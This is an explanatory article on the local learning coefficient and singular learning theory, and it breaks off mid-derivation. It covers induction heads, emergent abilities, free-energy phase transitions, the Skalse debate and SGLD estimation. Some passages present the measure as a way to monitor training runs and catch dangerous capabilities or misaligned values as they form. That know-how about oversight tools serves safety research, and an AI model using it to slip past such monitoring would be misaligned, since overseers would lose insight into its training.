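# The Local Learning Coefficient and Developmental Stages as Indicators of What a Model Is Learning

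## What the measure is supposed to tell us about a model in training

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a neural network is at a given point in its training. It comes from singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same function. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has been estimating the LLC repeatedly during training runs. They hope its rises and falls reveal when a model is learning something new, perhaps earlier than behavioral tests do.

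### Training, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small research model has a few million parameters and a large commercial one has hundreds of billions. A language model takes in text as tokens (words and pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its error on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if the model gave that token a one in two chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a one in a hundred chance. The loss is the average error over a large amount of text.

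Training repeats one small step millions of times. In each step, the training program works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss on a batch of text, then moves every parameter slightly that way. Researchers picture this as a walk through a loss landscape, where each location is a possible setting of all the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss there. Training follows a path that mostly leads downhill. The landscape has millions of horizontal directions instead of two, and the ground may be perfectly level in a great many of them. During training, the developer saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Nearly everything known about how models develop comes from examining these checkpoints afterward.

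### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each attention layer contains several heads. For each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to every earlier position and brings over a weighted mixture of the information stored there. Other layers, called MLPs, sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Researchers often leave the MLPs out of models whose inner workings they want to analyze.

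Transformers predict late tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more preceding text to use. This improvement, which involves no change to the parameters, is called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative score means that the extra text improves the model's predictions more.

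They traced much of this ability to a pair of cooperating heads, the induction circuit. Suppose "Marlow Finch" appears in a text and "Marlow" appears again a page later. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Finch" records that "Marlow" preceded it. At the second "Marlow", a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "Finch". The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it is more than a table of memorized phrases. It needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

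Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed a single attention head's output to see how much the predictions depended on it. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early window, just as the in-context learning score improved sharply. The training loss showed only a bump. To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, which normally takes heads in two layers. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models improved earlier in training.

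This evidence is strong for small attention-only models but, as Olsson and colleagues said, was mostly correlational for large models with MLPs. Later ablations provide some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that silencing every induction head in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters reduced the two smaller models to chance on a synthetic sequence task and left the largest with a little of its ability. Silencing an equal number of other heads had almost no effect.

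The induction circuit is the natural test case for any indicator of internal development because researchers know its mechanism, the behavior it supports, and roughly when it forms. The timing depends on the setup, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay the circuit's formation.

### Why the average loss is not enough

The bump in the loss was small because the loss averages over everything a model does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers had fitted smooth curves relating loss to scale across more than seven orders of magnitude, yet performance on some tasks stayed flat for most of that range and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic until about 2 × 10²² training operations, at 13 billion parameters, when their scores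 jumped well above chance. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

That comparison is between finished models of different sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes similar jumps within single training runs and reports one explanation for why the total loss still falls smoothly. If a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and the common ones before the rare ones, the small drops in loss can add up to what looks like a steady decline.

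Developers still rely on that sum. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed the loss as a yardstick that companies could share. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated from the record's 13 models that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Such a record shows the pace of progress, but not when each ability appeared. If a hazardous ability can appear with a little more training, testing last week's checkpoint offers limited assurance about next week's.

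Some of the abruptness, though, comes from how people score the model, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023. Suppose a task's answer is ten tokens long and only a fully correct answer gets credit. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80 percent accuracy per token, the score is 11 percent; at 90 percent it is 35 percent, and at 99 percent it is 90 percent. The underlying skill improves steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the general finding that exact-match scores jump where token-level probabilities follow a smooth curve.

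Wei and colleagues had anticipated this explanation. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models that scored no better than guessing. They doubted that it was the whole explanation, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer with every part correct. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, later tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score. Both continuous measures still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had dropped below a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) ties the choice of metric to what mastering the task means, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

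The metric argument explains some jumps but not others, as Barez and colleagues also conclude. Because exact-match accuracy is slow to reflect improvement, an internal indicator that moves before it may still do no better than the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which takes far less compute to measure.

### The coefficient and the program around it

Two checkpoints can have the same loss but differ in how freely their parameters can change without affecting it. For example, if two parameters affect a model only through their product, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, and if one is zero, the other can take any value. This freedom is called degeneracy, and a network with a lot of it is simpler than its parameter count suggests. The more degeneracy there is, the lower the LLC. When a model builds a new mechanism, parameters that used to be free have to take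 particular values, and the LLC should rise. When it finds a simpler way to do the same job, the LLC can fall. Nobody can calculate the LLC exactly for a realistic language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters near the checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises.

The plan to follow this quantity through training goes back to *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a July 2023 post by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues. They wrote it after a first meeting between SLT researchers and people working on AI alignment, and Timaeus, a research organization founded that year, took up the work. Most interpretability research examines the finished network, but the post proposed studying how its structure forms during training, one transition at a time.

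Its modest aim was to "advance the science of detecting when structural changes happen during training", find which parameters had changed, and relate the change to the rest of the network, so that evaluators would know when and where to look. The larger hope was to intervene and "prevent the formation of misaligned values or dangerous capabilities", or to abort the run. In the comments, John Wentworth gave a strategic reason to care about sudden changes in particular, which is that an outside observer can see where a slowly changing model is heading and has time to react, but may have neither advantage when the change is sudden.

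The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the post, was more cautious about timing than the phrase "early warning" suggests. Murfet told a reader that training and test performance are "lagging indicators of phase transitions", and that in a toy model the coefficient had shown sooner that a transition was under way. But Murfet did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form, and guessed that the information needed to understand the structure is present at the transition itself.

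The program could fail in several ways. Only a few important structures may form in transitions, while the rest accumulate gradually. Transitions might happen constantly with no way to sort them, or each one might involve most of the network. Researchers might also understand every structure and still be unable to explain the whole model from them.

### What "phase transition" means

The 2023 post relies heavily on the term "phase transition", which people use for very different things. Hong and Hong (2025) recount in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that in physics it means an abrupt change in some large-scale property of a system as a control such as temperature crosses a critical value. The standard example is the change in water's density when it boils. Wei and colleagues applied the term to a scaling curve that stays flat and then climbs. Barez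 and colleagues use it for any qualitative shift in behavior or internals, whether or not it is sudden.

In SLT, a Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings, and a phase transition occurs when the bulk of that probability moves from one region of the landscape to another as data accumulates. An ordinary training run has no such distribution, only a single point moving through the landscape, and the 2023 post notes that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle. The post still conjectures that most of what people call phase transitions in training are the SLT kind, because the same landscape shapes both processes.

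An S-shaped curve doesn't establish that a model has switched from one region to another, because the same shape can arise without a switch. Suppose an ability needs two parts and neither is much use alone. Improving one part makes improving the other more worthwhile, so learning starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Induction heads may be an example. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behavior, and their contributions added up to a sharp overall change.

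The program's later experiments rely on weaker assumptions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the Bayesian account as an analogy. It divides training into developmental stages, the stretches between plateaus in the curve of LLC estimates, and places no limit on how gradual a stage can be.

### Four separate claims

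Proponents of the LLC tend to conflate four claims that need different evidence: that the estimate detects internal change, that it changes before behavior does, that it identifies which capability the model will develop, and that it works on large models.

The detection claim is the easiest to test. It gains support if the curve turns at the checkpoints where independent methods, such as ablation or inspection of attention patterns, find a circuit forming, and if this happens again when researchers repeat the run from a different random start. It loses support if a known circuit forms while the curve stays flat, or if adjusting the sampler shifts the turns. Researchers who look for an explanation after seeing a turn can choose from many metrics, and one of them will probably have changed at about the right time. In the 2024 experiments, researchers correctly set the boundaries from the curve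 alone, but they then searched for matching changes, which carries this risk.

A stronger claim is that the LLC estimate changes before behavior does. Barez and colleagues describe language models in which attention patterns that track grammar appeared before scores on a grammar test improved, but this doesn't show that the LLC estimate detects such precursors in time. To show that, researchers would have to define beforehand what counts as an alarm and what counts as having the capability, then find that the alarm consistently comes first across runs, with few false alarms in runs where the capability never appears. It would count against the claim if the estimate and the capability changed together, or if the estimate changed before accuracy but not before the loss on the task itself. Hindsight can also make the estimate look more predictive than it is. The 2024 stage boundaries come from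 smoothing the LLC curve and finding where its slope is close to zero, and someone monitoring training live would not yet have the later checkpoints that make a plateau recognizable. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC largely retrospective and say that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

The measure is also supposed to indicate which capability a model will learn next. A single estimate for the whole model might rise by the same amount when the model forms an induction circuit as when it memorizes many phrases. The claim would be well supported if someone who had only the estimates, perhaps taken separately for different components or kinds of data, could predict the next capability better than someone who knew only how far training had progressed. The claim fails if different capabilities follow curves of the same shape.

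The language model in the 2024 experiments had about three million parameters and no MLPs. For a model a thousand times larger, the estimates would at least need to hold steady under reasonable changes to the sampler, at a cost a developer would pay. They would also need to track internal changes that someone has confirmed by other means. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because few mechanisms in large models are understood well enough to check against. Even for induction heads, the best-known of these mechanisms, the evidence gets weaker as models get larger.

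## The theory: why a model might learn in stages

Singular learning theory gives a mathematical reason to expect stages. With little data, a Bayesian learner should put most of its belief in a simple solution that fits roughly. With more data, that belief should move abruptly to a more complex solution that fits better. A simple solution here is one with a low LLC, which is defined by measuring a volume.

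### How much room there is around a solution

Take a parameter setting where the loss has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it in parameter space. Pick a tolerance ε and collect every setting in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. The volume of that collection, V(ε), shrinks as ε goes to zero. For small ε it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ (lambda) is the LLC. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and when m is 1 the logarithm drops out. The constant c depends on the solution but not on ε. Watanabe found this law for a model's best solutions overall, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to any single minimum. The loss in the definition is the average over the whole data distribution, not the training sample, so λ depends on the data as well as the network.

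When m is 1, halving a small tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying a setting whose loss is twice as close to the best takes λ more bits of information. In this sense, a solution with a high λ is complex.

A model with one parameter, w, is enough to show where the exponents come from. If the loss is w², it stays below ε as long as w is within √ε of zero. The length of that interval shrinks as ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval shrinks only as ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on w, the interval doesn't shrink and λ is 0.

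When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their exponents add up. For a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d², the region with loss below ε is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2, half the parameter count. If the loss around a minimum is flatter than quadratic in some direction, λ is lower than d/2.

Now suppose that only the sum of two parameters matters and the loss is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the region with loss below ε is a diagonal strip. As ε shrinks, the strip's width shrinks in proportion to √ε and its length stays the same. The learning coefficient is therefore 1/2, as if the model had only one parameter.

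The case u²v² arises when two parameters act only through their product and the best product is zero. The low-loss region is a cross that follows both axes and is widest at the center. Inside the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, its area is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The exponent is again 1/2, but the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2, so the region is larger than the strip. For a product of powers, λ is the smallest of the exponents that the factors would give separately. For u²v⁴, those are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4.

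| Loss near (0, 0) | λ | m | Share of the square with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| u², with v unused | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| u²v² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| u²v⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 19% | 6.2% |

A theorem by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a suitable change of coordinates turns any analytic loss (one that equals its own power series near each point) into products of powers like the toy cases in the last two rows. Mathematicians can then find λ from the powers, with a correction for how the change of coordinates stretches volume. The theorem also explains why λ is always a ratio of whole numbers. Nobody can carry out this change of coordinates for a trained transformer, so λ has to be estimated by sampling.

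### What curvature misses

An older way to describe the loss near a minimum uses the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. A large curvature means the loss rises steeply in that direction, and zero curvature means the loss is flat to second order. Researchers often summarize the Hessian by its trace (the sum of the curvatures), its largest curvature, or its rank (the number of directions with any curvature).

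A w⁴ term and a parameter that the model doesn't use both have zero curvature at the minimum, so the Hessian is the same for both. But the w⁴ term adds 1/4 to λ, while the unused parameter adds nothing. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) give the example of u⁴ + v⁴ and u²v⁴, whose Hessians at the origin are both zero but whose LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

The LLC, in turn, does not measure steepness. A loss of 1,000,000w² is far steeper than w², yet λ is 1/2 for both, because the steepness only changes the constant c. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues warn against picturing a low LLC as a broad basin.

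The Fisher information is a closely related matrix that measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the model's predictions. It equals the Hessian wherever the model reproduces the data distribution exactly. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information is nonzero in every direction at every setting, and singular otherwise. When two parameters affect the predictions only through their product, the Fisher information for those parameters is zero in at least one direction at every setting, and in all directions when both parameters are zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists symmetries, redundant parameters and rescalings that cancel out as the usual causes of singularity in neural networks.

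The Laplace approximation, which is standard in Bayesian statistics, replaces the loss around a minimum with a quadratic function. Its result includes the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. One flat direction makes the determinant zero and the logarithm minus infinity, so the approximation fails for the models people want to study.

The LLC also has the practical advantage that, unlike the Hessian, it doesn't change when parameters are rescaled in a way that leaves the network the same. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates changes λ. Such a change stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which affects c but not the exponent.

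### Free energy and the critical sample size

A Bayesian learner weights each parameter setting by its prior plausibility multiplied by exp(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the setting's average loss on them. The free energy, F, of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the total weight in that region. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability.

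The volume law leads almost directly to a formula for F. Let L now stand for the best loss in the region. Settings whose loss exceeds it by much more than 1/n get hardly any weight, because the exponential shrinks quickly. The total weight is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times the volume of the settings within 1/n of the best, and the law puts that volume at c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of the product is Watanabe's free energy formula:

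F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

The constant includes the effects of c and the prior. This argument is a sketch, but Watanabe's proof holds for singular models in general, under technical conditions on the loss and the data.

If two solutions have the same loss, the difference in their free energies comes almost entirely from the difference in λ times log n. With 10,000 examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 gets about 10,000 times as much weight. If their losses differ, the two main terms can pull in opposite directions. The first grows in proportion to n and the second only with its logarithm. A simple solution can therefore have the lower free energy while n is small, but a better-fitting one must overtake it eventually. Setting the two free energies equal and dropping the smaller terms gives the critical sample size:

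n / log n = (increase in λ) / (decrease in loss)

The right-hand side is the complexity added per unit of loss removed. The smaller this ratio is, the earlier the switch comes. The theory thus explains stages as a sequence of solutions that a Bayesian learner should go through as data accumulates, where each improvement in fit adds more complexity per unit of loss removed than the last. Very little changes between switches because one region holds nearly all the probability.

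### A network small enough to check

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests the formula on a network with 18 parameters. The network has to compress six input numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two internal numbers and then reconstruct the input. Each input number is a feature, which corresponds to an arrow in a plane. Six arrows can't all be at right angles to one another in two dimensions, so the features interfere, and the network limits the resulting errors with six adjustable offsets called biases.

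Chen and colleagues showed that regular polygons are points where the slope of the loss is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows of equal length point to the corners of a pentagon, and the network does not represent the sixth feature. In the 6-gon, all six arrows form a hexagon. The 6-gon fits better, with a loss of 0.04819 compared with 0.06874 for the 5-gon.

For these two solutions, λ is half the number of independent directions in which moving the parameters changes the loss. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so the hexagon has 17 such directions out of 18, and its λ is 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow (two parameters) and its bias (one more) can also move slightly without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and a λ of 7.

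At 100 examples, nL + λ log n is 39.1 for the pentagon and 44.0 for the hexagon, so the pentagon, with the lower total, holds most of the probability. At 1,000 examples the totals are 117.1 and 106.9, so the hexagon holds most of it. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher and its loss is 0.02055 lower, so the totals are equal when n / log n is 1.5 / 0.02055, or about 73. This happens at about 445 examples.

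Including the neglected constant delays the predicted switch to 601 examples, because Chen and colleagues used a prior that favors small parameters, and the hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon. They then drew samples from the actual Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets for each value of n, and sorted the samples by shape. The switch from pentagons to hexagons took place between 600 and 700 examples.

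That is a good result for a formula that becomes exact only as n goes to infinity. But the match depends on the constant, and Chen and colleagues assumed that most of the constant came from the prior because little theory exists yet for that term. They also warn against drawing conclusions from the match below about 400 examples, because the shapes become hard to classify.

### The same network under gradient descent

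Chen and colleagues also trained the network the ordinary way, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on small random batches. They used 1,000 examples and started the runs near a 4-gon (a square) to make training more likely to pass through several poor solutions. Fewer than a third of 30 random starts produced a visible transition. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the Bayesian distribution at 100 examples.

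The runs spent most of their time on plateaus, and the loss on each plateau matched that of a polygon from the catalogue. Whenever the loss dropped to the next plateau, the LLC estimate jumped. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". The estimates were in the right order, but their individual values were rough. For the most degenerate squares, the sampler returned negative numbers, which a true LLC can never be.

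No SGD run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the Bayesian experiment had confirmed that transition. With 1,000 examples and the prior term included, the formula gives the hexagon about 1,700 times the weight of the pentagon, yet SGD stayed with the pentagon or a close variant of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by high loss. Either would hinder SGD, which has to move through the parameters in between, but Bayesian probability can appear in a distant region as soon as the data favors it.

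They therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, a one-way link between the two kinds of transition. Under this hypothesis, every transition seen in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, but a Bayesian transition need not appear in training. By their analysis, all the transitions they saw fit the hypothesis except for two inconclusive cases, where the sample sizes were so small that minor errors in the estimates could change the result.

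The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues count a Bayesian transition whenever two solutions swap places in the ranking, even if a third holds nearly all the probability. Ignoring the constants, any solution with a lower loss and a higher λ than an earlier one will overtake it at some n. So the evidence mostly shows that the LLC estimate rose every time the loss fell. This regularity is real and supports using the curve to detect change, but it falls well short of showing that SGD follows the free energy formula.

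### From sample size to training steps

The formula ranks solutions for a given number of training examples, n, and has no variable for the number of training steps. In an ordinary training run, n stays fixed. Chen and colleagues' training set had 1,000 examples throughout, so the formula gives a single ranking for the whole run. Murfet, who worked on the toy-model experiments, calls the link between Bayesian transitions and jumps between training plateaus "not obvious". In January 2026, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* still described the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stages in SGD.

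*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, argues that the two kinds of learning are closer than they look. It cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. It also notes that adding the right amount of random noise to every step turns gradient descent into a sampler for a Bayesian distribution. But a sampler reproduces the distribution only if it runs long enough to cross from one region to another, and the missing hexagon shows how long that might take.

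In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studied gradient descent with a very small learning rate and added noise of equal strength in all directions, starting from a point where the loss is zero. On the loss u²v⁴, the parameters start on the line u = 0, where λ is 1/2, wander until they reach the line v = 0, where λ is 1/4, and then stay on that line. In general, Larsson's equations describe a pull toward more degenerate solutions that becomes overwhelming near them.

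This gives a reason why an optimizer that doesn't do Bayesian inference might end up at a low λ. Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the noisy process converges to it. The method also doesn't extend immediately to real SGD, where the noise isn't equal in all directions.

Larsson's result also concerns movement at constant loss, where λ goes down, whereas λ went up in the toy model's staircase. Both are compatible with the free energy formula, since a lower loss and a lower λ both reduce the free energy. But the formula predicts a switch at a critical sample size only when one solution has the lower loss and the other has the lower λ. If a new solution has both, its free energy is lower at every n, ignoring the constant, and a Bayesian learner would never have favored the old one.

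This is a problem for the theory because both transformers that Hoogland and colleagues tracked went through stages in which the LLC estimate fell while the loss was still improving. They say that fully explaining such stages is an open problem. Larsson's mechanism might partly explain them if something similar happens among solutions that are nearly, rather than exactly, equally good. Larsson lists whether this happens as an open question.

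One response has been to apply the theory to each checkpoint separately. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the region around each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model, with a prior that keeps the parameters near the checkpoint. Measurements then have a clear meaning even if the training run as a whole is nothing like Bayesian inference. But the theory no longer predicts stages, because a series of separate local models doesn't explain why the optimizer went from one to the next.

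### Skalse's criticism and the replies

In November 2023 the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which is still the most thorough critique of the theory's relevance to neural networks. It disputes the claim that SLT explains generalization, meaning good performance on new data. It doesn't rely on the objection about Bayes and SGD, because Skalse thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice.

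A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images and do well on new ones, even though it could have fitted the same images with countless functions that do badly on new ones. Singular learning theory (SLT) seems to explain why. After n training examples, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the best achievable by about λ/n, and its posterior probability concentrates where λ is low. Skalse replies that a low λ means that a particular model can represent a function easily, which may have nothing to do with whether the function is simple in the ordinary sense.

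Skalse's example is a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree up to four. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two parameters, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, a product of five. After one data point, x = 1 and y = 1, the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit perfectly. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ because more parameters around it can vary freely, so the machine will favor it over the simpler constant function.

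Murfet was not sure that the example worked, and it appears not to. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not its best value is zero, by the same reasoning as for u²v² above. With squared error and inputs spread over a range, every polynomial in the family has a λ of 5/2. Multiplicity then breaks the tie in favor of the constant function, for which it reaches 11, compared with 7 for x⁴.

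The general point still holds, as Murfet accepted. Lau and colleagues added a cleaner example to a later version of their paper, partly in response to Skalse. In it, a model with one parameter w computes w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model gives the lookup table, its output hardly changes with w, and λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, where it gives the simple function, λ is 1/2, so the model is biased toward the lookup table. Lau and colleagues conclude that a bias toward low λ can't by itself explain why neural networks favor simple functions, and they agree with Skalse that such an argument would be circular.

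How much this matters for real networks is still disputed. Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to SLT, called the polynomial machine pathological and expected λ to correspond to ordinary simplicity in practice. Skalse agrees, but says the argument then depends entirely on that extra assumption.

Hoogland argued that the polynomial machine is unrepresentative because it has the same freedoms at every setting. Networks have some freedoms only at certain settings. For example, a network might draw a graph made of straight pieces. If two neighboring pieces lie on the same straight line, the joint between them can slide along that line without changing the function. A simpler function has more joints that can move this way, and therefore a lower λ. This mechanism is plausible, but Hoogland offered it as an expectation about networks, not as a theorem.

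Murfet said that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with far too many parameters can generalize at all, but does not explain why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people care about. He conceded that some writing about SLT had given readers the wrong impression. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, also saw a gap between what people want from a theory of deep learning and what SLT currently provides. Murfet saw the value of SLT "in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure". Skalse, the theory's strongest critic, agreed that it might well help there, so the two sides are close to agreement on the use that matters for tracking a training run.

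Skalse's other objection bears more directly on that use. SLT's theorems describe the limit of infinite data and assume an analytic loss. Networks built from the common ReLU function don't have one, because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. Dmitry Vaintrob, who defended SLT against parts of Skalse's post, develops the worry about the limit in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. In a model with very many parameters, the formula's error at a realistic amount of data can be enormous, perhaps exponential in their number. The formula also requires the flat directions to be exactly flat.

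The loss 0.001w² + w⁴ shows why exactness matters. By definition, its λ is 1/2, because the quadratic term is larger close enough to zero. But the quartic term is larger until the excess loss drops below about one in a million, and a Bayesian learner needs roughly a million examples to detect differences that small. Before then, it behaves as if λ were 1/4. Few directions in a trained network are likely to be perfectly flat, so this effective exponent may govern learning there instead of the exact λ.

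Murfet answered that only experiments can settle whether the limit is a good guide, and that the formula had worked surprisingly well at small n in the toy model, which has 18 parameters. Murfet called it an open question whether the formula remains useful for language models.

Murfet and Vaintrob both take the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning more seriously than Skalse does. Vaintrob pointed out that small networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize the answers even though a general solution exists, and argued that this makes no sense unless the two kinds of learning are very different. Skalse answered that Bayesian learning also gives the memorizing solution some probability, and asked whether SGD finds it more often than that probability predicts, which nobody in the exchange had the numbers to answer.

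The polygons also show that a single value of λ gives little information about the function a network has learned. In one variant of the pentagon, the sixth arrow has length zero and the sixth bias is fixed at 1/12, so the network always outputs the average value of the feature it can't represent. Its λ is 8.5, the same as the hexagon's. A researcher who saw only the LLC rise from 7 to 8.5 could not tell whether the network had learned to represent a sixth feature or merely its average.

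## How the coefficient is estimated, and tests where the answer is known

The standard estimator comes from Lau and colleagues, who sample parameter settings near a checkpoint and record how much the loss rises.

### The estimator

The LLC estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training examples and β is usually 1/log n. The two always appear multiplied together, so it is simpler to call their product t, the inverse temperature. A sampler draws parameter settings w near the checkpoint w* with probability proportional to

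exp(−t · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favors settings with a low loss, more strongly when t is higher. The second favors settings close to the checkpoint, and γ is the localization strength.

The toy losses from the previous section show why this works. Suppose the loss is |w|^k and there is no pull toward the checkpoint. If the sampler draws w with probability proportional to exp(−t|w|^k), the average of t|w|^k is 1/k for any t. This gives 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, the same values of λ found by measuring volumes.

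For more complicated losses, the estimator relies on a theorem Watanabe published in 2013. When β is 1/log n, the average of nL over the samples equals the free energy, apart from smaller terms. The free energy is about nL at the checkpoint plus λ log n, so subtracting the first term and dividing by log n leaves λ. The theorem assumes that n is very large, that the checkpoint is a local minimum, and that the sampler draws correctly from a bounded region. In practice, none of these assumptions holds exactly, so the estimator needs testing.

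### Drawing the samples

Most researchers draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added:

1. Start from a copy of the checkpoint.
2. Take a random batch of examples, and compute the loss on it and the gradient (the slope of the loss in each parameter).
3. Change each parameter by the sum of three amounts: a step downhill of η/2 · t times the gradient, a pull back toward its starting value of η/2 · γ times the distance it has moved, and a random number with variance η. The number η is the step size.
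4. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times and keep the batch losses.
5. Discard the early losses, called the burn-in, from before the chain of steps settled down. Average the rest over several independent chains, subtract the checkpoint's loss, and multiply by t.

Each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint of their three-million-parameter language model, which took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU. Later runs used fewer chains and took about two hours on Google TPUs.

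| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The chain does not settle, and the estimate is too low | The chain becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or the run fails |
| Chain length | The estimate is too low | Computing time goes to waste, and the chain has longer to drift away |
| Localization strength γ | The chain escapes to a region of lower loss, and the estimate can turn negative | The pull drowns out the shape of the loss |
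| Inverse temperature t | Only steep directions register | The step size has to shrink, so chains need to be longer |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They recommend plotting the loss along the chain and adding steps until the plot is flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. They also use a check from an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which calculates a probability of accepting each step and rejects steps with too much numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but this probability is still a useful measure of the error, and they aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. In their guide, they recommend increasing the step size if the average falls below that range, which appears to be a mistake, since a low acceptance probability means the steps are already too large.

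Hoogland and colleagues try a grid of settings on the final checkpoint, then check the chosen ones on some earlier checkpoints, where chains are less stable. They want γ as small as possible without letting chains escape. They reuse the same random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. Reusing the noise makes sense for comparing checkpoints, but it makes a smooth curve weak evidence of a precise estimate.

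### One direction worked out by hand

For a quadratic loss, no sampler is necessary. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the exact value that a perfect sampler would return. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½μw², where μ is the curvature. Let r be 1/√γ, roughly the radius within which the pull keeps the samples. The sampled values of w then follow a bell curve with variance r²/(1 + t r²μ). Multiplying that variance by ½μ gives the average loss, and multiplying by t gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

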